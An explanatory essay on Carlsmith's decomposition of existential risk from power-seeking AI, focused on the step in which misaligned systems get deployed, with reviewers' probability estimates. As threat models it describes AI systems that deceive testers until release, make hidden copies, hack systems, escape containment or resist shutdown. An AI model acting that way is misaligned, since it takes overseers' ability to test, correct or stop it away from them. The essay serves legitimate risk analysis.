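# How AI Risk Estimates Handle the Chance That Misaligned Systems Are Deployed

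## What the deployment step is and how a risk decomposition works

Several researchers and forecasters have tried to estimate the probability that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe. They have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so many of them use a risk decomposition. They split the outcome into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. Their concern is usually misalignment, which roughly means that an AI system pursues objectives its designers did not intend. Once it is possible to build a misaligned system, someone normally has to put one to use before it can do enormous damage. This is the deployment step, and it depends on the choices of companies, governments and customers as well as on the technology.

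Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, sets out one of the leading decompositions. Its six premises run from the feasibility of powerful AI to an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Carlsmith later cut the report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press). His terms are worth learning first because expert reviewers and professional forecasters have since answered questions that use them.

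### Why a hard alignment problem is not enough

Carlsmith opens his discussion of deployment by comparing AI to planes. If nobody knew how to build a plane that reliably stays in the air, most people would stop flying after a few early disasters, and the death toll would stay low even though the engineering problem remained unsolved. He thinks that, without a counterargument, AI might go the same way. In a 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he used the example of a cleaning robot that kills its owner's cat. The maker would notice the problem before selling the robot or recall it soon after, so few cats would die. Problems with the robot's objectives would make it hard to build a profitable robot.

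Developers also have a financial incentive not to deploy unsafe systems. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders. If a technology is dangerous enough, the people in charge also risk their own lives, as the makers of a doomsday virus would.

In Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, one of the report's reviewers wondered how far the plane comparison applies. It is easy to make explosive trousers by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible way of making trousers ends in an explosion. The reviewer thought it was an open question whether a useful AI that is very unlikely to kill everyone is more like the safe plane or the safe trousers. That doubt is about how often the hazard arises, which is separate from the deployment step, where the question is what people do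 once it has arisen.

People might still deploy a risky system because a company can keep the gains while the rest of the world bears most of the risk, as with carbon emissions. A company with a competitor close behind could also lose its lead by waiting. Carlsmith does not think these incentives are decisive, since drug companies also gain from being first to market and have not obviously cut safety standards to compete, possibly because of regulation and legal liability.

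The chance of deployment also depends on the number of developers. If twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of misjudging a dangerous system badly enough to release it, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. These figures are invented, and real developers share methods and so would tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the combined chance. Still, anyone estimating this step has to consider the least careful developer with the necessary skill, because the typical one may be a poor guide.

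### Where deployment begins

Carlsmith counts a system as deployed once it moves from a development, laboratory or testing environment into a position of real-world influence. An AI that controls nothing directly still counts if people carry out its instructions.

Carlsmith treats deployment as a single moment, but acknowledges that this is a simplification. OpenAI, for example, released its language model GPT-3 first to a limited set of users, and later to others through an interface that the company still controlled. If a system keeps learning while in use, the distinction between training and deployment is even less clear. A power-seeking system might also break out of its training environment and gain influence in the world without anyone deciding to deploy it, which he calls unintentional deployment.

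Use inside the developer's own organisation is harder to classify. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that GPT-4 was available within OpenAI for six months before its public release, and a company may never release some other systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the developing organisation. Such systems can have permissions that outside customers never get, including write access to experimental code and the ability to launch training runs. They may also run under fewer safety constraints than released systems, though *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) offers this as speculation because outsiders can see little of what companies do.

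Even the word "exclusively" is disputed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) focuses instead on whether the developer uses the model for AI research, evaluations, safety work or maintaining its own infrastructure. It calls a model that only the developer can access an "unreleased model".

The definition of deployment can change an estimate. Under Carlsmith's wording, a system that rewrites its developer's training code plausibly already has real-world influence. Someone who thinks deployment begins at public release would treat the same system as not yet deployed, and would give the deployment step a lower probability for that reason alone.

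### Which systems the argument is about

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, after three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people.

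An AI that took over a chief executive's long-term planning would clearly qualify if it acted on its plans and understood what extra computing power would let it do, or what would happen if someone tried to switch it off. In 2021 Carlsmith judged that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, did not qualify because, although it planned, its model of the world covered only the Go board. A program that writes a good business plan on request, but has no objective of its own that the plan serves, does not qualify either. The standard is lower than "superintelligence", and a system could meet it while being mediocre at most things.

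Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned when designers did not intend it and it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. Incompetence alone doesn't count, so a misaligned system is more like an employee who cleverly steals from the company than one who gives a bad presentation. PS stands for power-seeking and narrows the term to unintended efforts to gain or keep power, for instance by making hidden copies, hacking into bank accounts or resisting shutdown.

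A system is *practically PS-misaligned* if it would seek power in such ways on some input it will actually receive in use. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity only to town A, although its designers wanted it to supply both town A and town B. This behavior is misaligned and possibly quite harmful, but it isn't power-seeking. Suppose the AI instead responds to those storms by hacking into outside computers to better work out how to supply town A. It is then practically PS-misaligned if it will encounter such storms, but practically PS-aligned if they never occur or if the operators always take it offline beforehand. Even in those cases, it fails the stricter standard of full PS-alignment, which covers every input that physics allows. Practical PS-alignment therefore depends partly on circumstances, and operators can sometimes secure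 it without changing the software.

The last term, *superficially attractive to deploy*, describes a system that looks useful and well-behaved enough for some decision-makers to want to use it. The cat-killing robot does not fit this description. As an example that does, Carlsmith describes genetically engineered chimpanzees, cleverer than humans, who will design vaccines and clean-energy prototypes in a laboratory in return for food and entertainment. They have no wish to help anyone, and would seize power in some circumstances if it brought them more food. But in a pandemic, there would be very strong pressure to use them to develop a vaccine. Some AI systems might win trust deceptively, by behaving well in tests so that they can gain influence later. Others might behave well on every test without deceiving anyone, then go wrong on an input nobody thought to try.

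### The six premises

In short form, with a label for each, Carlsmith's premises are that by 2070:

1. Timelines: it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment Difficulty: it will be much harder to build APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned in use than to build practically PS-misaligned ones that are still superficially attractive to deploy.
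4. High-Impact Failures: some deployed APS systems will seek power in misaligned ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars.
5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will scale up until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's fourth premise combines two events. In his talk, he described it as the claim that people will deploy misaligned systems and that serious failures will follow. No premise covers deployment alone, and shorter wordings of the fourth can omit it. In the philosopher David Thorstad's restatement of Carlsmith's later version of the argument, which Thorstad criticizes, the fourth premise describes misaligned systems seeking power but doesn't mention deployment (Thorstad (2026), *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, where it is labeled "Power-Seeking").

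### Multiplying the steps

The arithmetic rests on the chain rule of probability. For three events it reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain on Saturday. If it rains, there is a 20% chance that a family goes ahead with its picnic anyway. If it rains and they go, there is a 90% chance that the rain ruins the food. The chance that all three happen is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054, or 5.4%.

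The middle number needs the most care. In dry weather this family picnics 95% of the time, so over all Saturdays it picnics 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 72.5% of the time. Using 72.5% as the middle number would give a final answer of almost 20%, more than three times too high, because it ignores the effect of rain on whether the family picnics. The rule holds exactly even when the events are strongly dependent, as long as each factor is the probability of its event given the earlier ones.

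Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on all those before it, and the reviewers' form repeats this instruction, with the probability of Alignment Difficulty to be given "conditional on TIMELINES and INCENTIVES above". Estimators must therefore suppose that the earlier premises are true, including any they doubt, and revise their other beliefs to match. For example, a reviewer might think Alignment Difficulty improbable because ordinary testing will catch most bad systems. To estimate High-Impact Failures, that reviewer has to imagine a world where misaligned systems that are tempting to deploy are much easier to build than safe ones, and where testing has presumably helped less than expected. Carlsmith warns that people may find it hard to imagine this fully, and errors in conditioning can distort the product of the probabilities.

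His appendix has a small example of this effect. He compresses the argument to three premises and leaves out Incentives. The premise about alignment difficulty is worded almost the same, but he gives it a somewhat lower probability because it no longer assumes strong incentives, and without them a misaligned system would have more trouble looking attractive enough to deploy.

The product also covers only futures in which all six premises hold. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system might escape even if nobody found it attractive to deploy, that someone might build one out of scientific curiosity, and that a system that doesn't meet the APS definition might seek power anyway. He therefore regards his result as a lower bound on the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI over the period.

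### Existence, deployment and harm

People can build a misaligned system without deploying it, and they can deploy one without it causing great harm. In everyday talk about "misaligned AI", people don't distinguish between these events.

An estimator can learn little about risk from the mere existence of a misaligned system. Thorstad observes that a system that placed slightly too much value on humans drinking green tea would count as misaligned, and he would not be surprised to see some degree of misalignment. He separates the claim that humanity will soon develop and deploy many misaligned agents from the claim that such agents would pursue some value far enough to disempower humanity permanently, if they succeeded. He argues that the second claim requires much more drastic misalignment, such as an agent that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. His first claim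 covers both development and deployment, but an estimate of the deployment step has to separate them, because a laboratory may provoke a misaligned system into seeking power during a test built for that purpose, then retrain or scrap it without ever deploying it.

A misaligned system could also be deployed without causing great harm. Carlsmith mentions a laboratory that notices an AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, and operators could catch a system in ordinary use just as early. A misaligned system might also behave well for years after release because openly seeking power would risk detection. Carlsmith puts the fourth premise's threshold for great harm at about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The threshold applies to the combined harm from all deployed APS systems, so many moderate failures could reach it without any single disaster.

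Carlsmith defines a practically PS-misaligned system as one that will seek power on some input it meets in use, so some power-seeking follows once people deploy it under the expected conditions. The remaining uncertainty in High-Impact Failures is whether anyone deploys such systems at all and, if so, whether the damage reaches a trillion dollars.

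## Carlsmith's own estimate and where deployment sits in it

In April 2021, Carlsmith put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. He gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones to be true, and multiplied:

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Probability that this and all earlier premises hold |
|---|---|---|
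| Timelines | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that violate one of the premises, and would give a higher figure for a date later than 2070. He doesn't think the premises are precise enough for a prediction market. He uses numbers anyway because a phrase like "significant risk" makes it hard to see where people disagree.

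He bases the Timelines figure on his own forecast of AI progress and invites readers to substitute theirs. For Incentives, he expects agentic planning and strategic awareness to be necessary or very helpful for many tasks that people want AI to do. His 20% doubt comes mostly from the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems might do those tasks instead. He uses "incentives" in a broad sense. If the cheapest tables a factory can make are flammable, it has an incentive to make flammable tables, even though its customers would prefer fire-resistant ones. He gives Disempowerment only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage is still very far from humanity losing all its power, and people might correct the problem before it gets that far. He admits he hasn't thought much about the 95% for Catastrophe.

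### Which premises cover deployment

No premise covers deployment alone, but three of them touch on it. Incentives is about motives. Carlsmith first describes these as reasons to "build and deploy" APS systems, though his later section on probabilities mentions only building them. Alignment Difficulty compares how hard it is to build aligned and misaligned systems, and it could be true even if nobody deployed either kind, as long as the misaligned ones were tempting to deploy. High-Impact Failures is the first premise that requires an actual deployment.

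The fourth premise can be split in two, with everything conditional on the first three:

P(High-Impact Failures) = P(misaligned systems end up in use) × P(over $1 trillion of damage, given that they are in use)

Carlsmith gives only the product of the probability of deployment and the probability of great damage given deployment, 65%. The probability of deployment must therefore be at least 65%, and it could be much higher. If it were 95%, the probability of great damage given deployment would be about 68%, and most of the protection would come from catching or limiting failures after deployment. If it were 70%, the probability of great damage given deployment would be about 93%, and most of the protection would come from people choosing not to deploy.

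Carlsmith's written reasons fit the first case better. If the first three premises hold, he expects the less responsible developers to start using APS systems despite the risk, and others to feel pressure to follow. He doesn't put a number on this, so any figure quoted as "Carlsmith's probability of deployment" is an inference.

### How someone comes to deploy a misaligned system

Carlsmith begins his discussion of deployment with when a misaligned system first seeks power. It's better if this happens in the laboratory, where developers have more control over the system, and he expects some tests to try to trigger this behaviour.

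Misbehaviour that nobody notices in testing will probably continue after release, and even a system that behaved well in testing may go wrong when it gains new opportunities and abilities. Other things being equal, Carlsmith expects systems to make fewer visible mistakes as they get better at predicting the consequences of their actions. But developers may also get better at detecting bad behaviour.

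He then imagines the people in charge at a laboratory, company or government deciding what to do with a system that is in fact practically PS-misaligned. They can deploy it, test it further, retrain it or scrap it. Their choice depends on how likely they think it is that the system is aligned, and on what they expect to gain or lose in each case. In symbols, if p is their probability that the system is practically PS-aligned, the value they see in deploying it is:

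p × (value if aligned) + (1 − p) × (value if misaligned)

In Carlsmith's framework, decision-makers deploy a system if the value of deploying it is higher than the value of the alternatives. Carlsmith presents this as a toy model. Real decision-makers may never do such a calculation, and they may disagree among themselves.

Their p can be badly wrong. Its accuracy depends on how hard they have looked for problems, how good their tools are, whether the system has manipulated the tests, and how closely the tests resemble real use. It also depends on how well the developers can predict and control the circumstances the system will meet. People may judge better if they have dealt with alignment problems before, work in a field where everyone talks about them, or are better at weighing evidence.

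Carlsmith says that deploying an aligned system could bring profit, power, prestige or a cure for a disease. His other reasons to deploy are the momentum of scientific discovery, the need to keep up with a competitor, and the wish to stop someone else from deploying a similar system first. He weighs these against the downsides of deploying a misaligned system: an unreliable product that doesn't sell, legal penalties, damage to the company's reputation, and harm to the decision-makers, their families and everyone else.

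Some of the benefits of deployment don't depend on alignment. A company might make a lot of money from a misaligned system before the system does anything wrong. The company might also expect any failure to be small, rare or easy to contain. So even decision-makers who correctly suspect that a system is misaligned may choose to deploy it.

### Four factors that make deployment more likely

Carlsmith picks out four factors as especially important: externalities and competition, the number of developers, how useful the systems are, and deception.

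An externality is a cost that falls on people who have no part in the decision. Suppose a company is 95% sure that its system is aligned, and would gain $10 billion if it is right and lose $50 billion if it is wrong. Releasing the system looks worthwhile to the company, because the expected gain is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = $7 billion. But if a failure would cost the whole world $1 trillion, the same calculation gives an expected loss of $40.5 billion. These numbers are invented, but they show how a release can be sensible for the company and terrible for everyone else, even when both agree on the probability of failure.

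Carlsmith acknowledges that the comparison with carbon emissions has limits. The people who release a dangerous AI might be among its first victims, whereas the harm from emissions is usually delayed and falls mostly on others. But one release may add only a little to the total danger, and many small risks can add up to a catastrophe that no single system caused. He also doesn't think fear of death would stop everyone, since people have knowingly risked their lives for power, military victory, ideologies and scientific discoveries.

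Competition can make all this worse. Safety work takes time that a company could spend making its systems more capable. A company that would test for another year if its lead were secure may stop sooner when a competitor gets close. The competitor then has reason to cut its own testing, which puts more pressure on the first company, and this can continue until every company has either accepted more risk or dropped out. Carlsmith says this spiral is possible but leaves open whether it will happen with AI.

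As more organisations learn to build APS systems, they will probably differ more in their beliefs, values and legal obligations. Even if most are careful, a few may be overconfident, care less about harm to others, or work where regulation is weak. Carlsmith mentions the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the first organisation to release a system may be the one that most underestimated its dangers. Organisations that spend less on alignment could also scale up faster, so the least careful ones would have the strongest systems. But he notes that responsible developers may tend to have more money and talent, and that if alignment turns out to be easy, it will be easy for careless developers too.

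A misaligned system's chance of being deployed depends partly on how useful it is. A system that ignores instructions or immediately tries to hack its own reward signal is of little use, and even a reckless company will test its product before releasing it. But if a misaligned system does well in those tests, the company will be more tempted to deploy it.

Carlsmith uses his engineered chimpanzees to show how strong this pull could be. Besides designing vaccines, they could help someone win a senate race, make a billion dollars or gain a military advantage. People who refused their help would lose to people who accepted it. The chimpanzees might cooperate sincerely at first, but as their work spread around the world, they would find chances to seize power that they never had in the laboratory. People might use them even knowing the danger. The analogy illustrates only how people would treat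 a useful and dangerous agent. Carlsmith stipulates that the chimpanzees are dangerous, so the story is not evidence that real AI systems would be.

Deception makes tests less informative, because a system that wants the influence deployment brings has a reason to show testers the behavior they want to see. It might also appeal to moral concerns about how people treat it, and Carlsmith thinks some of those concerns would be legitimate whatever its motives.

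Carlsmith expects early systems to deceive crudely, somewhat like children whose lies adults easily see through. Developers would then know about the problem, and other AI systems might help them detect it. But a method that catches crude lies might fail against a system much cleverer than its testers, who might wrongly conclude that they had solved the problem. Unless developers deeply understand a system's objectives, they learn less than they would like when it passes a test for deception.

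### Why Alignment Difficulty gets 40%

Carlsmith expects full PS-alignment to be very difficult, particularly with methods like today's machine learning, where developers search for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour but don't directly control the systems' objectives. His third premise, to which he gives 40%, concerns practical PS-alignment, and he finds the difficulty of that much harder to judge. He would presumably have given the premise a higher probability if it were about full PS-alignment.

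Developers have several ways to prevent misaligned power-seeking. They can limit what a system is able to do, shape its objectives, or control its circumstances with monitoring and incentives. By the time anyone can build APS systems, it might not be very hard to remove most tendencies towards misaligned power-seeking. Carlsmith thinks that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training could help a lot, if developers also keep a realistic degree of control over the system after release.

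Carlsmith is also unsure how easily people could build misaligned systems that are tempting to deploy. A system that pretends to be aligned would qualify, but this is quite specific behaviour. The system has to care about what happens after its release, gain enough from being released, and avoid being caught by developers, who will probably be watching for deception. If deception fails, he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems. Regulation, liability, public backlash and personal danger would also make people less keen to deploy a system whose alignment was uncertain.

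A system can be tempting to deploy even if it deceives no one. It may be so profitable that its owners overestimate their ability to control it, and competition or irresponsibility may lead some people to deploy systems they know to be risky.

Regulation and liability are on this list because whether a system is "superficially attractive to deploy" depends partly on the people making the decision. A strict liability law could make a system less attractive without changing the system itself. The 40% therefore already reflects part of the deployment step, and some of the same incentives come up again later, in High-Impact Failures.

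### Why High-Impact Failures gets 65%

Carlsmith thinks the second and third premises, if true, raise the probability of a very damaging failure "a lot". He is pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change. He also doubts that developers will bear the full consequences of their choices, since the worst consequences fall on the long-term future.

He gives three main grounds for the remaining 35%:

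- He expects a good number of warning shots before any failure on this scale, so the premise can be true only if people don't respond to them adequately.
- The systems might have limited abilities or pursue only short-term objectives, which would limit the damage.
- Failures costing trillions of dollars are major mistakes, and markets, regulation, self-interest and altruism all give people strong reasons to prevent them.

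A warning shot is an early case of misaligned power-seeking in a fairly weak system, which people notice and correct. For example, an AI might lie to its developers or break out of a contained environment. The argument from warning shots is probably the most important one for deployment, because people who have seen such failures may hold back later systems.

Carlsmith thinks it would be too optimistic to rely on early warnings, even if AI progresses gradually. People may recognise a problem without being able to solve it. If developers penalise a system for lying, for example, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems may also give fewer warnings because they are better at predicting what people will catch, and developers could mistake the lack of warnings for success. Some developers might also carry on even if everyone knew the systems were dangerous. Carlsmith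 compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, yet emissions were still a growing problem when he wrote. He accepts that damage from AI might be faster and easier to trace, which could make people respond sooner.

The 35% is therefore not Carlsmith's probability that people hold misaligned systems back. The ground about limited abilities doesn't involve restraint, since it applies after a system is in use. The other two involve restraint only in some cases. After a warning shot, or under the threat of a lawsuit, a company might cancel a release, but it might instead release the system with better monitoring. Carlsmith doesn't divide the 35% among the three grounds.

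### The version with three premises

Some readers worry that splitting an argument into many steps makes the final probability too low, partly because people hesitate to give any single step a very high number. To check for this, Carlsmith includes the three-premise version in his appendix. He gives 65% to APS systems becoming possible and affordable, 35% to Alignment Difficulty, and 20% to deployed misaligned systems disempowering humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.55%, which he rounds to about 5%.

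Deployment has no factor of its own here either. The 20% has to cover releasing the systems, great damage, permanent disempowerment and the loss of humanity's future. The longer version covers these in its last three premises, whose probabilities multiply to about 25% (0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95).

The two versions are slightly inconsistent. The shorter one doesn't require strong incentives, so it covers every future the longer one does and more. Its total should therefore be at least as high, but it is about 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for the longer version. The gap is too small to matter, since Carlsmith treats all these numbers as rough.

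The figures for Alignment Difficulty also show how much the temptation to deploy depends on incentives. Its probability is 40% if strong incentives exist and 35% without assuming that they do. Since the chance of strong incentives is 80%, the probability if they don't exist must be about 15%, because 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%.

Carlsmith also reverses both versions to estimate the chance that things go well, in case the negative wording had affected his answers. He gets about 95%, which is consistent with his other estimates. The fourth premise in the reversed six-premise version is that APS systems won't encounter inputs on which they seek power in high-impact ways, and it omits the word "deployed". He was already used to thinking in terms of his six premises when he did these exercises, and he doubts that the exercises remove much bias.

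In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), the forum post announcing Carlsmith's report, Rob Bensinger pointed out that a 5% risk means being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070. He thought this was far too confident, and his first guess was that the many-step method had made the estimate too low. Carlsmith replied that people who don't divide a claim into parts can overlook how many things it requires. He thought that if a catastrophe did happen with one of his premises false, the false premise would most likely be Incentives or Alignment Difficulty, but he didn't think such scenarios made up more than about half of the risk.

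Half is a loose upper limit on the share of risk outside Carlsmith's premises, because a share that large would bring the total to about 10%, much more than the percentage point or two he said he would add. Still, someone who thinks accidental escape is the main danger could agree with all six of his probabilities and reach a higher total.

### His range and later revisions

When Carlsmith gave all the premises low and then high probabilities, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between roughly 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. The range is so wide partly because multiplying six probabilities compounds the differences in each. Six premises at 32% each give about 0.1%, while six at 86% each give about 40%.

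Two more general doubts made Carlsmith cautious. The whole story seemed to him a very specific way for the future to go, and he suspected that predictions of this kind are usually wrong. He also noted that the people he talked to most about AI risk, many of them friends and colleagues, were far more worried than most people, which could have biased his estimate upward, the opposite of what Bensinger complained about.

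In May 2022 he added a note to the report raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the premises and left the old ones in place. The total had at least roughly doubled, and any of the first five premises could have contributed to that. He might have come to think deployment was more likely, or he might just have expected APS systems sooner.

Carlsmith (2023), in *[Linkpost] Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, announced the condensed version that became his chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. He does not appear to have revised his figures for individual premises in the post, in the chapter, or anywhere else as of late 2026.

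His other writing from 2023 shows some of how his views were changing. In May, in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he wrote that he now gave less weight to his gut feeling, which had always made catastrophe seem less likely than his explicit reasoning did. In October, he discussed the superforecasters' much lower estimates in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). Their written arguments hadn't moved him much, but he had become somewhat more sceptical of his own view, partly because they disagreed with him and partly because financial markets and academic economists didn't seem to expect explosive growth from AI. He still compared their answers with his premise figures from 2021, including the 40% for Alignment Difficulty and the 65% for High-Impact Failures. Those figures are from his earlier estimate of 5%, and his published work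 doesn't show which ones he would change to get above 10%.

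## What the expert reviewers said

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review a draft of Carlsmith's report. Carlsmith (2021) published ten of the reviews that December in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He later added two more, by the forecaster Eli Lifland in October 2022 and the philosopher Ben Levinstein in July 2023, and posted replies to some of the reviews. An academic economist also sent a review but declined to make it public in this format.

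Besides Levinstein, the reviewers included three other philosophers (Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace) and several people who already worked on risks from AI, such as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A software engineer on an AI research team ("Anonymous 1") and an academic computer scientist ("Anonymous 2") chose to stay anonymous. The reviewers' estimates of the overall risk ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

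### What the form asked

Most of the reviewers filled in a standard form, in which Open Philanthropy asked for a rough probability for each of the six premises. It admitted that the premises were "imprecisely operationalized", meaning that nobody had settled exactly what would make them true, but it preferred even rough numbers to words like "plausible" or "unlikely". A footnote explained the numbers in terms of bets: someone who thinks Kanye West has less than a 10% chance of becoming the next president would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on 1 than if West takes office.

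One section of the form summarised Carlsmith's reasons for thinking that people might deploy misaligned systems, and reviewers could say whether they found those reasons persuasive. But they did not have to estimate how likely deployment was. In that section, Open Philanthropy asked for the probability of Alignment Difficulty instead. It asked for the probability of High-Impact Failures in the next section, which was about whether people could correct the problem after deployment.

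This arrangement may have affected the answers. A reviewer who had just read about reckless companies might have raised their figure for Alignment Difficulty, even though that premise can be true even if nobody deploys anything. When they reached High-Impact Failures, they were reading about containment and might have thought more about the size of the damage than about the decision to release a system.

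### The figures

The table gives each reviewer's probabilities for the two premises most closely connected with deployment, and their overall estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2070. The probability for each premise is conditional on the earlier premises being true, except where noted.

| Reviewer | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
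| Aschenbrenner | 40% | 65% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 15% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 90% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 65% | 80% | 12% |
| Lifland | 75% | 90% | 30% |
| Nanda | 70% | 63% | 9% |
| Soares | 95% (not assuming Incentives) | Merged with later premises | Over 77% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 40% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 30% | 0.00002% |
| Wallace | 30% | 95% | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 80% | 10% | 2% |
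| Anonymous 2 | No figure | Over 80% | Under 0.001% |
| *Carlsmith* | *40%* | *65%* | *5%* |

For High-Impact Failures, the eleven figures range from 10% to 95%, with a median of 65%, the same as Carlsmith's estimate. Soares wrote free-form comments and based his main estimate on Carlsmith's three-premise version, in which a single 95% estimate covers everything from deployment to existential catastrophe. He also went quickly through all six premises to test the method and gave High-Impact Failures 95%. Including that figure would raise the median to about 73%.

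The match with Carlsmith is not strong support for his number. The reviewers had already read his figures, which may have pulled their answers towards his. The middle answer is also Leopold Aschenbrenner's, and his figures for Incentives, Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures are identical to Carlsmith's. Only Aschenbrenner and Neel Nanda came within ten points of 65%. Five reviewers were at least 15 points higher and four at least 15 points lower.

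Some reviewers' figures for High-Impact Failures also apply to futures they consider very unlikely. Thorstad's 30% applies only if Alignment Difficulty is true, and he gives that one chance in a thousand. Anonymous 1 thinks Alignment Difficulty is very likely true but would rarely lead to a trillion dollars of damage. By contrast, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, gives 15% for Alignment Difficulty and 50% for High-Impact Failures. Their estimates of the chance that both premises hold, given the first two premises, are still close, at 8% for Anonymous 1 and 7.5% for Garfinkel.

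### Why people might use a system they shouldn't trust

Garfinkel said that Carlsmith's reasons why people might use systems they know to be misaligned changed his views more than any other part of the report, and that the story of the engineered chimpanzees helped. He had already seen many of the report's other points in drafts and conversations, so they were less likely to surprise him.

Garfinkel's overall estimate was still only 0.4%, partly because he doubted that severe misalignment would be hard to avoid. He imagined an AI whose trainers penalise it for anything close to violence and for using the one fire exit in its training environment. In a new building it might walk through other fire exits, because it had learned to avoid only that particular door. It would be misaligned but would still refuse to hurt anyone. Garfinkel thought that trainers would have to misjudge behaviour very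 badly, over a long period, to turn a harmless assistant into something that tried to conquer the world.

Carlsmith agreed that training specifically against power-seeking might work, and called it one of his main sources of optimism. But he worried more that trainers would reward good behaviour that had bad motives behind it than that they would reward visibly bad behaviour. That good behaviour could then persuade a company to release the system.

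Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought Carlsmith relied too much on rational cost-benefit analysis when discussing deployment and wrote too little about bias. Carlsmith's toy model allows for decision-makers who misjudge whether a system is aligned, but Nanda wanted more about why they would.

What might prevent a bad deployment depends on whether the company knows its system is risky. If it knows but expects other people to bear most of the harm, a law making it pay for that harm could change its decision. If its managers have convinced themselves that the system is safe, the same law will deter them less, because they don't expect to pay. An independent test might then help more, provided they can't ignore the result.

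Soares was much more pessimistic about people's judgement. He suspected that much of his disagreement with Carlsmith was over the words "superficially attractive to deploy". He didn't think a system would have to look very good for developers to deploy it. He thought they would feel cornered, and that strong social and psychological pressures would help them believe that things were fine despite signs to the contrary. He expected the final stage of AI development to resemble the bungling of *Catch-22* more than the dutiful competence of *Saving Private Ryan*, citing the response to the coronavirus as evidence. He found it quite plausible that someone would run an extremely powerful system on internet-connected computers with no restrictions.

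Carlsmith replied that if the head of a laboratory saw an AI drawing up plans to kill everyone, the reaction would go well beyond retraining it until the plans stopped. He was less sure about subtler warning signs, and thought a lot would depend on how close the race between developers was. He also said that some kinds of incompetence make people safer. For example, the public may be suspicious of any strange technology, and governments may regulate it heavily after a small accident.

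He expected long delays between building an advanced system and using it widely, as happened with electricity and self-driving cars. He thought bureaucracy, regulation and fear of new technology would cause most of the delay, and special concern about misalignment less of it. An army, for example, wouldn't put its nuclear weapons under the control of the first advanced AI it acquired. These delays offer less protection when a developer uses a system internally, because the developer doesn't have to find a customer or wait for a cautious institution to adopt the system.

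Lifland gave High-Impact Failures 90% and thought Carlsmith's premises missed cases where people deploy systems that aren't superficially attractive. He put the risk under the six premises at 30%, and the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at about 35–40%. The difference of 5 to 10 percentage points covers every route outside the premises, so he gave at most that much to unattractive systems. Soares's view would put many of the same cases inside the premises, since he expects desperate or overconfident people to be attracted to systems with obvious flaws.

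### How many developers have to be careful

Anonymous 1 thought Carlsmith's comparison with climate change was misleading, because far more people and companies can emit carbon than will be able to build APS systems. Governments could find it easier to regulate a handful of developers, and developers might find it easier to agree among themselves.

The number of developers can make a large difference. In the earlier invented example, the chance that at least one of twenty developers released a dangerous system was about 64%. With three developers, it would be about 14%.

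But the comparison with climate change is also too optimistic in one respect, because no single company's emissions can ruin the climate, whereas one developer's mistake with a sufficiently powerful system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. A small group of developers is therefore safer only if it stays small and no member is especially careless. Lifland thought Carlsmith's framing led people to underestimate the problem of having many developers.

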